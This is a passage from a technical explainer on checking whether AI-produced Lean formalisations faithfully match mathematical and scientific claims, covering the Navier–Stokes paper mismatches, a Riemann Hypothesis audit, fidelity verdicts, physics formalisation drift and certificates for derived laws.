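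In another example, the author's proof is correct. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the theorem is that the trace of *A*² is never negative when *A* is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof changes coordinates so that *A* becomes diagonal, which makes the trace of *A*² the sum of the squares of the new diagonal entries. The model's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates. It expands the trace as the sum of all products *a<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>ji</sub>* and uses symmetry to replace each product with *a<sub>ij</sub>*². The Lean proof could therefore have been exactly the same if the author had made a mistake in changing coordinates.

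### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether their solutions can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that they can, and it released a Lean formalisation with the paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but find it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University described it as "not written for humans". When a paper is that hard to read, readers may be tempted to rely on the formalisation as evidence that it is correct.

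In October, Bastounis and colleagues published a comparison of parts of the paper with the Lean code. One mismatch concerns a function *F* on a square whose opposite edges are joined. *F* is smooth and has average value zero. Write *N* for the rate of change in one fixed direction, and *N*<sup>−1</sup>*F* for the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is *F*. Write ‖*G*‖<sub>*r*</sub> for the largest absolute value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The paper has the bound

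‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C<sub>m</sub>* ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>,

while the closest Lean theorem leads to

‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K<sub>m</sub>* ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>.

The Lean bound is weaker because it uses one more derivative of *F* to control the same derivatives of the result. If *F* oscillates at a high frequency *k*, each extra derivative multiplies the size by roughly *k*, so the right-hand side can be much larger.

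The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up *F*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. Taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies this by |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>, and undoing *N* can add another factor of |*k*|, which leaves |*k*|<sup>−3</sup>. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of a given size grows in proportion to |*k*|, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses an auxiliary theorem that works with the power −4, so it needs one more derivative. By this count, the paper's stronger bound looks right, but Lean didn't check it, so a reader has to do the calculation or trust someone who has.

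Another mismatch appears where the paper proves that two solutions of its equations must be the same. Write *w* and *π* for the differences between the two solutions' velocities and pressures, and *χ* for a function that equals 1 out to distance *R* and then falls smoothly to 0. Let *B* measure the size of *w* in that region and *A* the size of its gradient. The paper bounds |∫ *π w* · ∇*χ*| by

(*C*/*R*) [(*B* + 1)*B*<sup>1/2</sup> + *R*<sup>−3/4</sup>*B*<sup>3/4</sup>],

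and the Lean code bounds it by

*C* [(*B*<sup>1/2</sup> + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*<sup>−7/4</sup>*B*<sup>3/4</sup>].

The last terms agree, but only the Lean bound contains *A*. The paper shows that *B* can be large only if *A* is, but this can't be used to eliminate *A*, so the paper's bound doesn't follow from the Lean bound by substitution.

The two proofs also use different methods. The paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about the same operator, but this requires an extra derivative, which introduces *A*. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's holds at almost every time.

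Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. Their prompts pointed to the passage and mentioned their concern, so this is weak evidence that a model would find such problems on its own. The researchers describe checking the examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. They expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but have made only a preliminary examination of it.

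They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the written Navier–Stokes proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem but differs from the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That is plausible and would explain the evidence. It would also mean that Lean has checked only one of the two proofs, so the written one still needs referees. OpenAI says its code repository contains formalisations of the "results" in its papers. That may well be true of the main theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound can't cite the Lean code for it.

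The main theorem's hypotheses raise a different problem. Option C of the official problem statement allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any external force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize question is settled but the more important one is still open. Three other mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without a force of this kind. A formal statement could therefore match the official wording exactly and still not support the headline that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

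### Why no program can resolve every ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program, however advanced, can faithfully translate every possible text. They show that the task is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given computer program, whether it will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every input.

The argument uses a sentence that looks trivial. A textbook gives a polynomial *p* in the variables *n*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x<sub>k</sub>* and defines *n*\* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x<sub>k</sub>*. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n*\* + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

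The algebra is easy, but *r* exists only if *n*\* does. If *p* is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *n*, then every *n* has the solution *x*<sub>1</sub> = *n* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so there is no *n*\* and the remark doesn't refer to any number. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark.

An AI that only has to write a proof that Lean accepts can define *n*\* with `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. Lean functions must return a value for every input, and `sInf` returns 0 for the empty set. If the set is empty, the code therefore sets *n*\* = 0 and *r* = 1 without raising an error, and Lean accepts a valid proof of a theorem that is now about the number 1.

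To avoid this mistake in general, a translator must be able to tell whether *n*\* exists. For a single *n*, showing that *p* = 0 has no solution means showing that an endless search would never succeed, which is a version of the halting problem. Even with a device that could solve that problem, a translator testing *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually find *n*\* if it existed but would search forever if it didn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method, even with such a device, can always tell whether *n*\* exists when the polynomial has at least nine of the *x* variables. They can make the problem as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

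This worst-case result means that any translation program must give a wrong answer, or none, on some possible input. It doesn't estimate how often that happens with real papers. The theorem would still hold if a program correctly translated every paper ever published, which is possible in principle because the number of papers is finite and a program could store a correct translation of each.

The theorem also assumes a translator that must always either translate faithfully or declare that translation is impossible. The limit doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "undecided". A translator could also add "suppose *n*\* exists" as an explicit hypothesis. This weakens the claim, because the author took its existence for granted, but it lets the reader see the assumption.

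Eigner and colleagues cite the result as a reason to keep a human in the loop. The theorem alone doesn't support that, because there is no reason to think a person could decide every case either. A better reason is that authors know which reading they intended. A person can also still check one short statement despite the theorem, and for *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *n* this takes a single line of algebra.

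An attempt to translate whole textbooks is more informative about failures in practice. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2026 Meta project, by Rammal and colleagues, that reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. According to the project's paper, 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but when members of the Lean community examined the results, Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent concluded that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

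These are forum comments about parts of the collection, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books, but they describe something much worse than an occasional slip. The project had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems, which evidently missed many bad translations.

### How to audit a statement

A person can still do much better than this for a single important theorem, because the part that needs reading is usually short. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof but a one-line statement. Miranda thinks the reader needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This saves the most reading when the definitions come from a well-used library. If a project introduces hundreds of its own definitions, the part that needs reading can run to many pages.

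Authors can make this check easier. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) comes with four files that contain only definitions and theorem statements and import only Mathlib. One of its tables lists how the authors established each result and any extra axiom it needs, such as the assumption that a particular computer search returned "true". *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) also restates its main theorems using only Mathlib, in the format that Comparator uses.

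An audit can then go through six steps:

1. Before looking at the code, write down the claim in the author's words, with its objects, quantifiers, hypotheses and conclusion. If it has two readings, write down both.
2. Look up the definition of every term in the formal statement, and the definitions behind those, as far as ones that other people have already tested.
3. Look for default values, such as 0 for the smallest element of an empty set.
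4. Read the code back as an ordinary sentence, word for word, and compare it with the claim.
5. Change one hypothesis or number and run the proof again.
6. Derive consequences that are known to be true, or prove that the statement is equivalent to another version.

*Reading back* catches some errors that are surprisingly easy to miss in code. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* include a theorem called `primes_are_odd`, with these hypotheses and conclusion:

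```lean
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The theorem's name suggests that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal statement is that if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous. Lean accepts it because anything follows from a contradiction. One way to test for this is to replace the conclusion with `False`. If the new statement can still be proved, the hypotheses contradict each other.

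The notes distinguish vacuous statements from two other kinds of unfaithful statement. An over-constrained statement has extra conditions, so proving it establishes less than the author claims. An under-constrained statement leaves conditions out, so it covers cases that the author's claim doesn't. Lean can accept all three kinds.

Hypotheses need a separate check because `#print axioms` lists only axioms. The notes describe a formalisation in which some corollaries depend on a condition that nobody has shown to hold. These corollaries are labelled as conditional, but a reader who relied on that command alone would miss the condition.

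*Default values* are harder to spot, since the code looks like normal mathematics. For positive *x*, the square root of *x* equals exp(½ log *x*). Mathlib sets log 0 to 0, so at *x* = 0 the formula gives exp(0) = 1, but the square root of 0 is 0. A formal theorem that used the formula for every *x* ≥ 0 would be about a slightly different function. For every division, logarithm and "smallest number such that", the auditor should check whether the input could fall outside the range where the operation makes sense.

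If an AI translates the code back into ordinary language, it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the code. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the new translation needs checking just as the first one did. Eigner and colleagues therefore reduce the risk, but don't remove it, by giving the auditor only the agreed claim, the source and the final code, without the reasoning of whoever wrote the code.

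Changing a hypothesis and rerunning the proof gives clearer evidence when the proof still passes than when it fails. If Lean accepts the proof without a condition the author considers essential, either the author is mistaken or the formal statement does not mean what the author intended. But the proof may fail only because a tactic was written for a different expression.

### An audit of Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis

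The Riemann Hypothesis is a good test because its formal statement is short and so much now depends on it. In the author's words, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's definition is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
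```

Read back literally, the formal statement is that for every complex number *s*, if `riemannZeta` is 0 at *s*, and *s* isn't −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* isn't 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Several small details could have made the formal statement wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and the statement would be false because zeta is 0 at −2. Lean also rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 would equal 0 if 1 and 2 were treated as natural numbers. Here Lean treats them as real numbers because `s.re` is a real number.

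The auditor then has to look up `riemannZeta`. The textbook definition begins with the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + ..., which converges when the real part of *s* is above 1, and extends it to the rest of the complex plane. Loeffler and Stoll explain that Mathlib instead starts with an integral Λ<sub>0</sub>(*s*), subtracts 1/*s* and 1/(1 − *s*), and multiplies the result by π<sup>*s*/2</sup>/Γ(*s*/2), where Γ extends the factorial function.

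It isn't obvious that these are the same function, but proving known properties of zeta for `riemannZeta` helps to check. Loeffler and Stoll's project proved that `riemannZeta` satisfies Euler's formula, which writes zeta as a product over the primes when the real part of *s* is above 1. There is only one way to extend that function smoothly, in the sense used for complex numbers, to every other point except 1. The project also proved that `riemannZeta` equals π²/6 at *s* = 2 and satisfies the equation that relates zeta at *s* to zeta at 1 − *s*. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass all these tests.

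The one remaining point is *s* = 1, where zeta has no value. Lean sets 1/(1 − 1) to 0, so `riemannZeta` has a value there anyway, as a side effect of earlier choices in the construction. When Loeffler first announced the formal Riemann Hypothesis, it didn't exclude *s* = 1, as the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the value there had been 0, *s* = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason.

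The value is ½(*γ* − log 4π), where *γ* is a constant of about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the original statement happened to be equivalent to the intended one. Mathlib's definition now includes the condition *s* ≠ 1, so readers no longer have to work this out. Lean gave no warning, and people found the problem by reading and discussing a public statement.

An auditor should decide in advance which changes to a formal statement ought to affect whether it is true. Removing the condition *s* ≠ 1 has no effect, because `riemannZeta` isn't 0 at 1, and this doesn't suggest that the statement is faulty. Removing the exception for trivial zeros should make a proof impossible, since −2 is then a counterexample. If Lean still accepted a proof after that change, something would be badly wrong.

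A second formal version offers a further test. Loeffler and Stoll mention one by Gomes and Kontorovich, who used the function *η*(*s*) = 1 − 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> − .... The two functions are related by

*η*(*s*) = (1 − 2<sup>1−*s*</sup>) *ζ*(*s*).

The factor in brackets is 0 only when 2<sup>1−*s*</sup> = 1, which requires *s* to have real part 1. So *η* and *ζ* have the same zeros in the strip where the real part of *s* is strictly between 0 and 1. All the non-trivial zeros of *ζ* lie in that strip, so the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that every zero of *η* in the strip has real part 1/2. This statement needs no exceptions for trivial zeros or for *s* = 1.

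Loeffler and Stoll suggest proving in Lean that the two formal versions are equivalent, but hadn't attempted it when they wrote. Such a proof would be strong evidence that both versions state the intended claim, because different people wrote them from different definitions. If one had a mistake that mattered, the proof would probably fail, though it could still succeed if both had the same mistake.

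It is also reassuring that the definition came first. Loeffler and Stoll published their article in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge released his proof.

### Verdicts on fidelity

Eigner and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal audit with five possible verdicts. They haven't run the audit on their own sample claims, so the examples below apply their definitions to cases from their paper and from Bastounis and colleagues.

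| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | The checks found no difference from the claim | A Lean theorem that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*, if the audit confirms the match |
| PROOF-CHANGED | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The cubic with the wrong factorisation |
| NOT PROVEN | A faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps | MATLAB's attempt to prove that *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup> is never larger than 1/e |
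| UNDECIDED | The auditor can't establish whether the two match | "The largest value is 0.37", before the author explains whether it is rounded |
| STATEMENT-CHANGED | The formal version establishes something else | The bound that needs five extra derivatives where the paper has four |

If several verdicts apply, the worst one is the final verdict. STATEMENT-CHANGED is the worst, and the others become less severe from the bottom of the table to the top. The pressure bound in OpenAI's paper has a different proof as well as a different formula, so its verdict would be STATEMENT-CHANGED. A changed statement is worse than even a failed proof because readers are likely to take it as an answer to the author's question.

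Each verdict applies to a single claim, so one paper can receive several. A single label for the whole paper would hide differences between its claims. For example, if the final Navier–Stokes theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, its verdict would be PROOF-CHANGED, even though two of the intermediate bounds would be STATEMENT-CHANGED.

To reach a verdict, the auditor extracts the claims from the source again and lists which code is supposed to check each one. Any disagreement with the original list needs an explanation. The auditor also records each mismatch and its severity. A changed statement is critical, and the audit stops until a person decides what to do. A different number is major, and a difference in notation that nobody has yet proved harmless is minor. These categories can overlap because changing a number often changes the statement, so two auditors might grade the missing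 derivative differently.

The rules also forbid ten acts unless a person approves them, including replacing a claim with an easier one, adding a hypothesis without disclosing it, quietly repairing the author's argument, and reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled. A loop that revises the code until it compiles rewards several of these acts.

Eigner and colleagues' two-claim example shows how much material an audit would have. One claim is that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. It doesn't specify whether 0 is a natural number, but this doesn't matter because 6 divides 0. Wolfram Language and Lean both proved the claim directly. MATLAB couldn't at first, so its code wrote *n* as 6*k* + *r* and checked the six possible remainders. That argument is correct, but the step saying that the six cases cover every *n* appeared only in a comment. MATLAB never checked it,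 and reading the code back literally exposed the gap.

The other claim is that the largest value of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup> is 0.37. Lean refuted this as an exact value and proved it as a rounded one. An auditor would still need to confirm that the Lean statements contain the original function and range, not just a number the AI had calculated beforehand. The author would then have to choose between the two readings, as a later section discusses.

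The five verdicts describe how well the code matches the claim, not whether the claim is true, so a report also needs to give the tool's result. For example, if the author meant exactly 0.37, the Lean code could match the claim perfectly and refute it, and the paper should print 1/e instead.

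## Formal methods for science outside pure mathematics

Scientists in other fields also derive conclusions from assumptions, and a proof assistant can check those derivations too. What it checks is a conditional statement,

(*A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> and ... and *A<sub>n</sub>*) → *C*,

where the *A*s are the assumptions and *C* is the conclusion. In the invented abstract about school outbreaks, a proof can show that the infection dies out if the model is right and the transmission rate is low enough. It can't show that a real disease leaves people without immunity, or that pupils mix evenly, as the model assumes.

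A proof still helps with the empirical question. If the derivation is valid and careful measurements contradict its conclusion, *C*, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Without the proof, researchers would also have to consider whether the algebra was wrong.

### Translating physics into Lean

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, used AI models to translate university physics, mostly quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, into Lean. They started from 200 derivations that consisted only of equations. GPT-5.1 turned each one into a question with a worked answer, and a physicist checked that the two matched. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a Lean proof and revised it until it compiled. The physicist asked the model how well the code matched the answer, then either accepted the code or requested changes. After three rounds of changes, the code went into the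 dataset even if the physicist had not accepted it.

The resulting dataset, FormalPhysics, took one physicist a month and cost about $50. All 200 proofs compile, but another AI model judged that only 72% of the formal statements preserved the logic of the original. That percentage is rough, because a second AI judge was usually much stricter when both graded the same output. For example, the first judge accepted the logic of 76.5% of GPT-5.1's unaided translations, and the second accepted 28%.

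The researchers' own reading of the proofs is more informative. They found four ways the formal version departed from the physics, and a single proof can show several of them.

| Kind of drift | How common | Example | What Lean verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse: a simpler object replaces a physical one | Over 75% of quantum mechanics proofs | A quantum state, which is a vector, becomes a single complex number | A complex number times its conjugate is its squared size |
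| Abstraction elevation: an abstract property replaces a calculation | About 25% of all proofs | The energy of a charge, which requires an integral along a path | *x* − 0 = *x* |
| Proof strategy substitution: the proof takes another route | About 33% | A direct differentiation becomes "equal functions have equal derivatives" | The intended statement |
| Implicit premise selection: unstated conditions become explicit | About 25% | A derivative that requires a quantity to be positive | The result, under conditions the reader can now see |

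Notational collapse can remove exactly the part that makes a result quantum mechanical. One problem in the dataset concerns an oscillator with position *q* and momentum *p*. It defines *N* = ½(*q* − i*p*)(*q* + i*p*), which expands to

*N* = ½(*q*² + *p*² + i(*qp* − *pq*)).

In quantum mechanics, *q* and *p* are operators, and their order matters. In suitable units *qp* − *pq* = i, so the number operator is *N* = ½(*q*² + *p*² − 1). The −1 is the reason a quantum oscillator still has some energy in its lowest state. The Lean version treats *q* and *p* as complex numbers, for which *qp* − *pq* = 0, so the −1 disappears. Lean checked the algebra correctly, but the proof doesn't apply to quantum operators.

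A derivation of Gauss's law for gravity shows the other serious kind of drift. The law relates the gravitational field across a closed surface to the mass inside. The Lean theorem takes three real numbers, *S*, *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>, assumes that *V*<sub>1</sub> = 4π*GV*<sub>2</sub> and *S* = *V*<sub>1</sub>, and concludes that *S* = 4π*GV*<sub>2</sub>. The main fault is that nothing in the theorem makes *S* an integral over a surface or *V*<sub>2</sub> the mass inside it, so the proof works for any three real numbers that satisfy the assumptions. Assuming *S* = *V*<sub>1</sub> matters less, because it stands for the divergence theorem, which a textbook would also cite without proof.

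Under the fidelity audit's labels, collapse and elevation usually count as STATEMENT-CHANGED, and a new proof strategy counts as PROOF-CHANGED. Making a hidden premise explicit is usually an improvement, but it was the only kind of drift in just 2% of the proofs. A list of axioms would not reveal any of these problems, because the physics is in the theorem's definitions and hypotheses.

Meadows and colleagues also tested models on translating the statements alone. A small specialised model, Kimina-7B, produced code that compiled 51.5% of the time, against 14.5% for GPT-5.1 in a single attempt. But the first AI judge found that Kimina preserved the logic in only 10.5% of cases. Kimina was a much worse translator than GPT-5.1, even though its code compiled more often.

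### Proving theorems in quantum theory

Ax-Prover starts one step later, with a formal statement that has no proof. *Ax-Prover* (Del Tredici, McCarran and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on a general language model. The first coordinates the work. The second sketches a proof, turns each step into a small Lean statement marked `sorry`, and then replaces the markers with proofs one at a time, searching Mathlib and reading Lean's error messages. The third compiles the result and accepts it if it has no errors or `sorry` markers. This check is weaker than Comparator's because it doesn't compare the finished theorem with a trusted copy.

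The Ax-Prover team wrote a benchmark of 134 problems in quantum theory and gave each system one attempt per problem. Ax-Prover, running on Claude Sonnet 4, proved 96% of them. The specialised provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover proved 61% and 57%, and Claude Sonnet 4 without the Lean tools proved 40%. The comparison favours Ax-Prover, because it could call the model up to 200 times per attempt while the others had to write the whole proof at once. The problems are also fairly easy, with proofs of at most about 50 lines, and the models are now old. The gap between 40% and 96% for the same model is still good evidence that access to Lean's feedback helps.

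These scores cover only the step from formal statement to proof. One kind of problem asks for a proof that the type of matrix the theory uses to represent measurable quantities has real numbers on the diagonal. Lean can confirm this, but a physicist has to decide which matrix describes a given instrument.

Formalising an argument can also reveal a mistake in it. Del Tredici and colleagues report that a mathematician on their team spent two days checking a recent cryptography paper with Ax-Prover, and that this exposed an error in the original approach.

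### Deriving Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates the time two bodies take to orbit each other to the distance between them. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, list axioms from which it follows. Write *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> for the masses, *d* for the distance between the bodies, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> for their distances from the centre of mass, *ω* for the angular speed, *T* for the period and *G* for the gravitational constant. All of these are positive. For circular orbits, the axioms are:

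1. *m*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>, which defines the centre of mass.
2. *d* = *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>.
3. *F<sub>g</sub>* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*d*², Newton's law of gravity.
4. *F<sub>c</sub>* = *m*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>*ω*², the centrifugal force on the second body.
5. *F<sub>g</sub>* = *F<sub>c</sub>*, so the forces balance.
6. *T* = 2π/*ω*.

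Axioms 3, 4 and 5 together give *Gm*<sub>1</sub>/*d*² = *d*<sub>2</sub>*ω*². From axioms 1 and 2, *d*<sub>2</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub>*d*/(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>). Substituting this gives *ω*² = *G*(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)/*d*³, and axiom 6 then gives

*T* = √(4π²*d*³ / (*G*(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>))).

Jupiter's average distance from the Sun is about 5.20 times the Earth's. If the planets' masses are negligible, its period should be 5.20<sup>3/2</sup>, or 11.86, Earth years. Astronomers observe about 11.86 years. Including Jupiter's mass, which is about a thousandth of the Sun's, would change the prediction by only about 0.05%.

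The proof establishes the form of the equation, given the axioms. The distances and periods come from measurement, as does the evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Jupiter's orbit is slightly elliptical, so strictly speaking a proof for circles doesn't apply to it, but the close match is evidence that the idealisation introduces little error here. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity explains the difference. The derivation above is still valid, but axiom 3 is only approximately true.

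### Testing whether a fitted law follows from theory

AI systems often work in the opposite direction and look for a formula that fits some data. Many formulas usually do. AI-Descartes, the system that Cornelio and colleagues built in the 2021 work, uses theory to choose between them. Its input is a set of measurements, a list of axioms, the operations a formula may use, and limits on error and complexity. The system first searches for formulas that fit the measurements. A theorem prover then tests whether each one follows from the axioms. If a formula *f* doesn't follow, the system measures how far it is from the formula that does, *f<sub>B</sub>*, for example by the largest relative difference:

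*β* = max |*f*(*x*) − *f<sub>B</sub>*(*x*)| / |*f<sub>B</sub>*(*x*)|.

The researchers tried this on Kepler's third law, with data on the solar system, planets around other stars, and pairs of stars that orbit each other. None of the fitted formulas followed exactly from the axioms. For the solar system, the best was *T* = √(0.1319*d*³) in scaled units. It was within 0.64% of every measurement but left out the masses, so it would fail for heavier companions. The results for pairs of stars, also in scaled units, show how the fit to data can mislead:

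| Formula for the period | Largest error against the data | Largest error against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A long sum of powers of *d*, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| (√*d*³ + *m*<sub>1</sub>³*m*<sub>2</sub>/√*d*) / √(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>) | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| √(*d*³/(0.9967*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)) | 0.53% | 0.08% |

Of the three formulas, the one that fits the measurements best is the furthest from the theory, probably because it also fits the measurement errors. The last formula is almost Kepler's law, with 0.9967 where the law has 1, and it is the only one that depends on all the variables correctly.

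An example from chemistry shows the opposite risk, of trusting a formula because it is derivable. Langmuir's theory describes how gas molecules stick to a surface. Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be the number of sites on the surface, *S* the number still free, *L* the number with a molecule, and *P* the pressure. Each site holds at most one molecule, so *S*<sub>0</sub> = *S* + *L*. Molecules arrive at rate *αPS* and leave at rate *δL*, and at equilibrium the two rates are equal. It follows that

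*L* = *P*/(*c*<sub>1</sub>*P* + *c*<sub>2</sub>), with *c*<sub>1</sub> = 1/*S*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> = *δ*/(*αS*<sub>0</sub>).

A fitted formula contains numbers, such as 0.709, that do not appear in the axioms. The system therefore replaces them with unknowns and checks whether the formula follows from the axioms for some positive values. Using data on isobutane and silicalite, a synthetic porous material, it proved that the form of *P*/(0.709*P* + 0.157) can be derived. But this formula missed one measurement by 51%, while another candidate, whose form suits a surface with two kinds of site, was within 10% of every measurement. The proof was valid, and the most likely explanation for the bad fit is that the sites on silicalite are not all alike.

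The theorem prover also ran out of time on nine of 14 candidate formulas for the two gases in the study. Of the other five, it proved two derivable and three not derivable.

Data can also help choose between sets of axioms. When the researchers replaced the constant speed of light in Einstein's theory with a Newtonian assumption, the new axioms were consistent but implied that moving clocks don't slow down. None of the formulas fitted to atomic clock measurements was compatible with this implication.

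*Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical* (2025) describes AI-Noether, a system that looks for missing axioms. It recovered Newton's law of gravity when given Kepler's law and the other axioms. This is a good way to generate a hypothesis, but the recovered axiom needs evidence of its own. Citing it as support for Kepler's law would be circular, because Kepler's law was part of the input.

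### Certificates for optimisation and numerical results

A certificate is extra output that lets someone check a result without repeating the search for it. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) introduces AI-Hilbert, a system that produces certificates for scientific laws. Unlike AI-Descartes, it uses the axioms during the search for a formula as well as afterwards. The axioms and laws must be polynomial equations or inequalities. The system turns the theory and the data into an optimisation problem, and a standard solver returns a candidate law and the multipliers that connect it to the axioms.

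Langmuir's law has a certificate short enough to check by hand. The axioms say that *S*<sub>0</sub> − *S* − *L* = 0 and *αPS* − *δL* = 0. The certificate is the identity

(*δ* + *αP*)*L* − *αPS*<sub>0</sub> = −*αP*(*S*<sub>0</sub> − *S* − *L*) − (*αPS* − *δL*).

Anyone can multiply out the right-hand side and confirm that it equals the left. If both axioms hold, the right-hand side is 0, so the left-hand side is also 0, which is Langmuir's law. The multipliers are −*αP* and −1.

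Cory-Wright and colleagues report that their system derived Kepler's third law, an equation for the flow of liquid through a pipe, and a formula for the power of gravitational waves. If one axiom is false and conflicts with the others, the system can use the data to identify it. If the axioms are incomplete, the system returns a certificate that the law is approximately derivable, which is not a proof of the law.

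Similar certificates can settle questions about the smallest value of a function. Suppose a numerical program reports that *x*⁴ − 4*x* + 3 is smallest at *x* = 1, where it equals 0. Like MATLAB with *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup>, the program can't exclude a lower value elsewhere. But the identity

*x*⁴ − 4*x* + 3 = (*x*² − 1)² + 2(*x* − 1)²

excludes one, because a sum of squares is never negative. Some polynomials are never negative but can't be written as a sum of squares, so failing to find such an identity doesn't refute a claim. Solvers also work with rounded numbers. If one returns 1.9999998 where the exact coefficient is 2, the identity fails when someone multiplies it out, and the coefficients have to be made exact before a proof assistant will accept them.

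For a single computed number, the certificate can be a pair of bounds. For example, a program might give 1.4142 as the positive solution of *x*² = 2. Exact arithmetic shows that 1.414² is below 2 and 1.415² is above it, so the solution lies between 1.414 and 1.415, regardless of how the program computed its answer.

### Verified code for analysis and simulation

Verifying a program's code covers every result the program can produce, while a certificate covers only one. The checker starts with the program and a specification, a precise statement of what the program should return. It describes in the proof assistant what each instruction does, then proves that the output meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. The GPU project described earlier applies this approach to programs for graphics processors, which run many simulations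 and most AI models.

The specification has to describe the arithmetic the computer uses, because a proof about real numbers can certify a program that gives wrong answers. For example, one textbook formula computes the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A few lines of algebra prove that this is correct for exact real numbers. But if a program applies the formula in standard double precision to the values 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003, whose variance is 2/3, its answer can only be a multiple of 128. This is because the two quantities it subtracts are both about 10<sup>18</sup>, where double-precision numbers are 128 apart.

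Even a proof that accounts for rounding error can't show that the variance was the right quantity to calculate. For a simulation, the specification might be that the code correctly solves the equations on a grid. A separate theorem can bound the difference between the grid solution and the exact one, but only measurements can show whether the equations describe the real system.

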